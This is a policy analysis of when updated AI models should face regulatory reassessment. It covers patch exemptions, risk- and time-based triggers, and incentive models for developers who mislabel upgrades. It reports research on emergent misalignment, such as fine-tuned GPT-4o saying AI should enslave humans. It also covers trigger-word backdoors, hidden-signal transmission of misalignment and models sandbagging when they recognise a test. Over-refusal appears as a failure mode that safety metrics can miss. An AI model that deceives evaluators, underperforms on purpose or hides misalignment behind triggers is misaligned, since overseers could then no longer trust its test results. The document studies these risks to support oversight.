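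A developer can't rule out these side effects by counting refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a model that refuses everything would pass all of the study's safety measures. Refusal counts also miss how harmful the answers are. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), versions of GPT-4o-mini given further training on general-purpose data answered relatively few of the harmful test requests, but one of the answers was a threat to kill the user for voting. Evidence about a patch should therefore cover harmless requests as well as attacks, and include what the model writes when it answers.

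Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones frontier developers sell, and some used deliberately one-sided training data. A frontier developer would normally mix in harmless examples and test the result, so the percentages don't predict what a patch to GPT or Claude would do. The experiments are still good evidence that training done purely for safety can change behaviour that has little to do with the original flaw. The developer's protective purpose therefore isn't enough to justify exempting a retrained model.

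### A protective update that caused outages

Changes outside the weights can also go wrong, as a serious failure in ordinary software shows. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update for Falcon, a program that watches business computers for attacks. The update contained only data describing suspicious behaviour, with no new program code. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the data called for 21 input values but Falcon supplied only 20, and computers crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

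CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could no longer start properly. Technicians had to repair them by hand, so customers took much longer to recover than CrowdStrike took to withdraw the update.

CrowdStrike had sent the data to its customers without first trying it on a small group of them. A short trial would probably have exposed the fault, so preventing the outage didn't require a month of reassessment. The company later introduced staged releases for this type of update.

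The CRA makes some allowance for disruptive updates. It doesn't require automatic updates in products for professional networks where users wouldn't reasonably expect them, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations. Owners of consumer products can postpone an update or turn automatic updates off. People who use a chatbot on a website usually can't, so the developer has to limit the damage from a faulty patch by releasing it to a small share of users first.

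### Three designs for an AI exemption

A legislator could exempt AI safety patches in at least three ways. The designs differ most in who classifies the change and what the developer must show afterwards.

| | Full exemption | Release first, report later | Reversible changes or changes outside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides that a change is a safety patch?** | The developer | The developer at first; the regulator can overrule it | The developer, applying a technical test that an auditor can check |
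| **What evidence is owed afterwards?** | None, or records that the regulator can request | An early notice, then test results by a fixed date | Proof that the weights are unchanged, or that a rollback works |
| **How could a developer misuse it?** | By calling an upgrade a patch | By selling an upgrade until the report is due | By adding abilities through tools or instructions |

**Full exemption** gets patches out fastest because the developer doesn't have to file anything or wait. The CRA comes close to this but still requires up-to-date records, and an AI exemption should require at least that. If the developer records the flaw, the change and why it thinks no other risk has increased, a regulator can check the claim later.

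Misuse of the exemption would be hard to detect even with records. The CRA's bundling rule would deny an exemption to a coding upgrade hidden in refusal training, but only if someone discovered the upgrade. Reviewers of ordinary software can look for an undeclared feature in the code, but with a retrained model they need the training data or a test that happens to reveal the new ability.

**Release first, report later** has a partial precedent in the CRA's rules for actively exploited vulnerabilities. According to SKW Schwarz, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of establishing that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The complete report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available, so users can have the patch before the report is finished. The FDA has also used deadlines for fixing and disclosing dangerous flaws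 in medical devices.

A rule for AI patches would have to cover more than exploited flaws, because developers are most likely to be deterred from patching when only they know about the problem. The rule could require them to describe the flaw, the change and the rollback plan in a notice within 24 hours of releasing the patch. Test results could follow within 14 days and should compare the patched model with the last fully assessed version on attack prompts, harmless requests and dangerous capabilities. The 14-day limit is illustrative. It would be long enough for existing automated tests but not for new ones, since the EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

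This design exposes users to a patch that the developer hasn't fully tested. A staged release reduces the number of people affected, and the developer should still run a brief test for obvious failures before it begins. The rule also needs a consequence for missing the deadline, such as a duty to restore the previous version and keep a temporary filter in place. Otherwise a developer could earn money from a disguised upgrade for two weeks and then ask for more time. It could also release a new "patch" every 13 days so that the version in use is never fully tested. Limiting the number of patches with unfinished reports would prevent that.

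**An exemption for reversible changes or changes outside the weights** leaves the least room for argument about motives. To show that the weights haven't changed, a developer can check that the cryptographic hashes of the weight files, which are short fingerprints of their contents, match before and after the update. To show that a change is reversible, the developer can document that it has practised restoring the old version and how long that takes. OpenAI had to restore an old version of GPT-4o.

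However, neither test measures risk. A developer can make a model far more dangerous without changing its weights, for instance by connecting it to new tools. CrowdStrike's update changed no program code and was easy to withdraw, yet it disabled millions of computers.

A better version would exempt only changes that restrict what the model can do, such as blocking more requests or removing a tool. These resemble the CRA examples of tighter firewall rules and disabled interfaces. This exemption would cover the first response to many flaws but not the retraining that may have to follow, so a developer could be tempted to keep a weak filter permanently.

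Like a change control plan, all three designs create a cheap route that gives developers a reason to mislabel upgrades. In the payoff model, the upgrade was worth $100 million before any costs and $79 million if the developer met the reassessment duty. If the patch route costs $0.1 million, mislabeling the upgrade as a patch is worth $99.9 million minus the expected penalty. With a $50 million fine and a 5% chance of detection, that comes to $97.4 million, so the developer does better to cheat. If the regulator repeats a few capability tests on every exempt patch and raises the chance of detection to 60%, cheating is worth only $69.9 million and the developer does better to report the upgrade.

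The second and third designs work best together. The developer could use the narrow exemption to add a restrictive filter immediately, record it, and tell the regulator afterwards. It could then release a retrained model to a small group of users under the reporting deadline, and to everyone once the tests on harmless requests and dangerous capabilities are complete. A full exemption for retraining is hard to defend because too many models in the experiments became safer on one measure and worse on another.

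## Triggers based on risk or on time

Exemptions and pre-authorized change classes depend on what kind of edit the developer makes. A regulator could instead require a review when the model's risk has changed by more than a set amount (a risk-based trigger) or on fixed dates, whether or not the developer thinks anything important has changed (a time-based trigger).

### Small edits with large effects

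The best argument against judging an edit by its size comes from an experiment with insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability, without comment or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

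The retrained model also behaved differently on topics unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same retraining. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

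The team also trained models on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests, and those models didn't become broadly misaligned. The secure and insecure edits were the same size, so a threshold based on the number of training examples or the amount of compute would treat them alike. Insecure code also didn't cause broad misalignment when the user in the training data had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers hypothesize that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content.

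Later experiments produced the effect with other data and smaller edits. Betley and colleagues describe work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that one misaligning training run takes roughly 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end chip. At about 10^15 operations a second, a 75-minute run uses less than 5 × 10^18 operations. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, so the run would use less than 0.001% of the original compute for a model of that size. The EU's threshold for companies that modify someone else's model is one third of the original compute.

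A developer can cause the effect without changing the model's weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight examples of bad financial or sports advice into the prompt as the assistant's earlier answers, and about a third of the model's scored answers were misaligned. When they presented the same advice as documents, the rate was 1% or lower.

Reading the training data isn't a reliable check either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment through sequences of numbers, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

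Some researchers doubt how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the misaligned models almost at once, but differences in answer length turned out to explain most of this effect. *Position* (2026) found misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, which is close to the rates other studies reported for deliberately harmful data. Harmless training may misalign models slightly, or the usual test may count answers that aren't signs of misalignment. Neither paper restores the case for edit size as a measure of risk, but both give reason to be careful about the tests that would replace it.

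### Large edits with little effect

A developer can also change a great deal without affecting how the model behaves. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples: storing the model in a different file format, running it on different chips, and using a more efficient algorithm that produces identical results. If engineers spent months rewriting the software that runs a model, a threshold based on changed lines of code would make this a major modification, even if users got the same answers as before. The AI Act's Recital 128, with its example of a new operating system, has a similar weakness.

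Speed is an exception, because Pacchiardi and colleagues assume that the model still works at a similar pace. A model that became ten times faster could give the same answers and still be more useful to an attacker.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Pacchiardi and colleagues examined when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. They propose either measuring the change in behaviour directly or predicting it from facts about the modification. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

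For direct measurement, they prefer to compare capability profiles. Testers score the original and the modified model in four broad cognitive areas, then add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. This total is the L1 distance. The study also considers the L∞ distance, the largest single difference. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | L1 distance from original | L∞ distance from original |
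|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 | – | – |
| First update | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second update | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The second update is 0.4 from the first on the L1 measure, and the two steps of 0.3 and 0.4 add up to the full distance of 0.7. L1 distances add up this way as long as successive updates don't move the same capability in opposite directions, which makes the measure useful for tracking many small changes. If a third update returned area 1 to 4.0, the steps would total 1.1, but the model would be only 0.3 from the original. A regulator should therefore compare each version directly with the original.

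The other direct method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means the two models always choose the same answer with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more often than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Suppose the original and the update each get 80% of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models would then agree about 65% of the time. If these two agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.71. Comparing their overall scores would not reveal that they answer one question in ten differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues still favour capability profiles because CAPA depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

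Predicting the change would take fewer resources than measuring it. Possible predictors include the cost of the edit, its compute, and the amount and variety of its data. To test these, the researchers propose applying one modification method at different strengths to several models and checking which predictor best matches the change in capability profiles. For example, a tester could store the weights of three small models at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision and measure how much each model changes.

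The study proposes this experiment but reports no results, and it leaves the threshold to policymakers. The insecure-code experiment suggests that predictors of this kind would miss some of the most important changes, since the secure and insecure training sets contained the same number of examples. The researchers knew of no technique for calculating in advance the most that a given amount of training might change a model, and they doubted that one would be available soon.

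The capability profile has two further problems as a risk-based trigger. It counts losses as well as gains, so a safety patch that removes dangerous knowledge could register as a large change. It also leaves out propensities, which were what changed in the insecure-code experiment and the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile but leave that for future work.

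A benchmark called EMERGE comes close to supplying one. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use 3,202 test items to compare a model before and after training on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They leave out test items from the subject the model trained on, and they track refusals and general ability separately so that a loss of ability isn't mistaken for malice. In tests of eight models and thirteen training datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened. A trigger should therefore have a limit for each behaviour, because a single average could hide a sharp rise in deception if other behaviours improved.

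### Quick tests that decide whether a full one is due

A risk-based trigger is circular, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether testing is required. The practical solution is to run a quick test on every change and a full assessment only when the quick test finds a problem.

The EU code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, already works partly this way through its lighter-touch evaluations. These don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment, such as using outside evaluators or giving testers enough time. Developers must justify in their safety frameworks when they run these evaluations. They can set those points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power during use, or what the model has access to.

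METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example set of trigger points. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it as a template and doesn't present it as its own recommendation. The imaginary developer in the template runs quick tests during development each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles, after every phase of post-training, and before giving new teams access to the model or giving the model new tools. A rule that required a quick test after all post-training would have covered the insecure-code edit, however small it was.

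In the earlier payoff model, the safety patch was worth $0.8 million to the developer but cost $1.4 million to report. Suppose a quick test costs $0.05 million and takes a day, and one patch in twenty fails it. The developer would release the nineteen that pass and hold back only the one that fails, because that one would need the full process. On average, it would gain about $0.69 million per patch, so it would no longer have a reason to hold back every patch.

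### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The code also contains a more formal comparison, in its Appendix 2. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it compares well with a safe reference model. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
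- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three criteria of its own. First, the developer must not reasonably foresee any **risk scenario**, meaning a way the model could contribute to a disaster, that differs materially from those for the reference model. A patch that teaches a model to refuse requests for attack code should easily meet this criterion, but one that sends suspicious requests to a second AI agent with its own tools might not.

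The second criterion is about **benchmark scores**. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick, state-of-the-art tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase if it doesn't materially raise the risk. A coding upgrade would often fail this criterion, even if the developer called it minor.

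The third criterion is that the developer **knows of no difference** in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee causing a material increase in risk, and has no other grounds to suspect one. For the second and third criteria, the developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error.

These criteria are stricter about capabilities than about propensities. The second requires tests, but only of what the model can do. A change in how the model tends to behave matters only under the third, which depends on what the developer knows or could foresee. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o might have passed the second criterion because the training gave it no obvious new ability. Before researchers published the effect in February 2025, a developer could also have argued that nobody would foresee it. Requiring a test of propensities, such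 as EMERGE, would close this gap.

A model that passes for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outsiders free access to study it after release. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update and doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. Passing reduces the work in an assessment under Measure 7.6, but the developer must still do one. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

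It isn't clear whether a model that received these exemptions can become the reference for the next one. If it can, each version could be slightly riskier than the last, and the total increase in risk could become large. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every version with one that received a full assessment.

### Retesting only what the change affects

The code lets developers reuse earlier results that still hold, which can make reporting much cheaper. Suppose the $1 million reporting cost in the payoff model is made up of $0.2 million for testing each of the code's four mandatory risks and $0.2 million for writing. If the patch affects only cyber offence, the developer could retest that risk for $0.2 million and write a shorter update for $0.1 million. If this takes five days instead of 20, the delay costs another $0.1 million. Reporting the patch would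 then cost $0.4 million, half of what the patch is worth, so the developer would report and release it.

The hard part is showing that the other results still hold. For a new filter, an engineer can often work this out from the design. For a retrained model, the developer can't assume that training on one subject hasn't affected behavior on others, because of emergent misalignment. It should first run a quick test across all four risks and the main propensities, then repeat the full tests only where the quick test shows a change. If the quick test cost $0.05 million, the developer would still be $0.35 million better off than if it held the patch back.

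### When test scores mislead

Quick tests can miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain conditions. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. They also found that their models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in a code format. Domingues and colleagues point to earlier work in which attempted repairs hid the misalignment, so models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context changed. A developer could release such a model as a successful patch.

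A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, for example by deliberately underperforming. The EU code requires developers to minimise this problem in full assessments, but not in lighter-touch tests. The lighter tests are therefore the easiest for a model to cheat on, and they are also the most likely to decide whether a patch needs more scrutiny.

Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to draw out its full abilities. In the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in one of the company's assessments. The employee argued that the model was so far below the danger thresholds that better testing wouldn't have changed the result. A trigger set at a 1% or 2% change has no such margin, so the same error could determine whether the model is reassessed.

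Developers can also exploit the tests by training a model on the test questions, or by choosing the judge and cutoff that give the best result. Domingues and colleagues cite a study in which the misalignment rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with different judges or cutoffs. A regulator can limit this by fixing the scoring method before the developer runs the test, keeping some questions secret and occasionally rerunning a test itself. Secret questions are especially useful because a developer that relabels an upgrade could otherwise tune it to pass.

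### Reviews on fixed dates

With a time-based trigger, the label on each update matters much less because the review takes place anyway. If a review every six months replaced the duty to assess each change, the developer in the payoff model would pay for two assessments a year, however many changes it made. It could release the patch and the upgrade immediately and would gain nothing by calling either of them minor. But users could spend up to six months with a change that nobody has fully assessed.

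The EU code uses both systems, since it requires an assessment before release and a Model Report update every six months. By passing off the upgrade as minor, the developer would therefore still avoid the 20-day delay, worth $20 million in the example, but the false label would be harder to defend at the next review.

The developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model is unchanged or similarly safe, or if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month. The exceptions for unchanged and similarly safe models again give developers some room to call major changes minor. However, the developer's claim must cover everything that has changed since the last report, which is harder to defend after ten model updates than a claim that the latest update was minor.

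Anthropic's experience shows that frequent reviews can displace more thorough testing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, which a compute threshold can miss. Anthropic later changed the interval to six months. *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, an online discussion, quotes the company's explanation that the shorter interval forced teams to "prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

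This is a company's account of its own voluntary rule, but it is one of the few direct observations of reassessment displacing other safety work. It supports Microsoft's concern about diverted staff more than the fear of delayed patches. A critic in the same discussion objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. The critic wanted it to commit to a full assessment every six months.

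That trigger no longer applies. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth revision in less than five months. A developer can change a review interval it set itself, so outsiders can rely less on a voluntary schedule than on the one in the EU code.

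### Ten updates that each pass

Time-based reviews are particularly useful for catching changes that are individually too small to trigger a reassessment. Suppose a model has a risk score of 100 at its last full assessment, and the rule requires a new assessment if an update raises the score by more than 1% over the previous version. The developer then releases ten updates that each add one point. The first raises the score by exactly 1% and each later one by slightly less, so none triggers a new assessment. The final score is 110, 10% above that of the last assessed version.

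| Rule | When the developer must reassess |
|---|---|
| No more than 1% above the previous version | Never |
| No more than 1% above the last fully assessed version | At the second update, when the score reaches 102 |
| No more than 5% above the last fully assessed version | At the sixth update, when the score reaches 106 |
| Review every six months | At the end of six months, whatever the score |

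The 5% rule leaves room for small patches but still catches gradual drift. It also removes the benefit of splitting.

Larger changes are also easier to measure. Suppose the score comes from hacking tasks, and the model's success rate rises from 20% to 22% over the ten updates. With about 3,000 tasks per version, the margin of error would be about as large as the 2-point rise. To measure a single update's 0.2-point rise equally well, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks per version. A developer could therefore test every update honestly, detect no change each time, and still end up with a riskier model.

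A periodic check on accumulated small updates would serve the same purpose. CERRE suggests one for the AI Act's high-risk systems as a possible safeguard, in case leniency toward single updates undermines the rule, but doesn't specify an interval or a limit. The natural starting point would be to compare the current system with the version in the last conformity assessment, since providers must already keep that documentation.

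### The gaps between reviews

By The Future Society's count, a company releases an update about every two and a half weeks, so the ten updates in the example would take about 25 weeks. The score could reach 110 just before a six-monthly review. If an early update were as harmful as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, waiting for the review would leave it in use for most of that time. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because users noticed the problem, but users would be much less likely to notice that a model had become better at helping with a cyberattack.

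Shorter intervals reduce this exposure but bring back the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its three-month rule. Quick tests at every weight change can cover the time between full reviews with less work than more frequent full reviews would take, and a limit on cumulative change can trigger a full review early. Serious incidents should also trigger one early, as they already can under the EU code.

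Fixed dates also let a developer plan around reviews. It could release a risky upgrade the day after one review and earn almost six months of revenue before the next. A regulator could make this harder by holding some reviews at short notice. The developer would then have to keep its tests ready all year, which should be a modest burden for a company that already runs them on every update.
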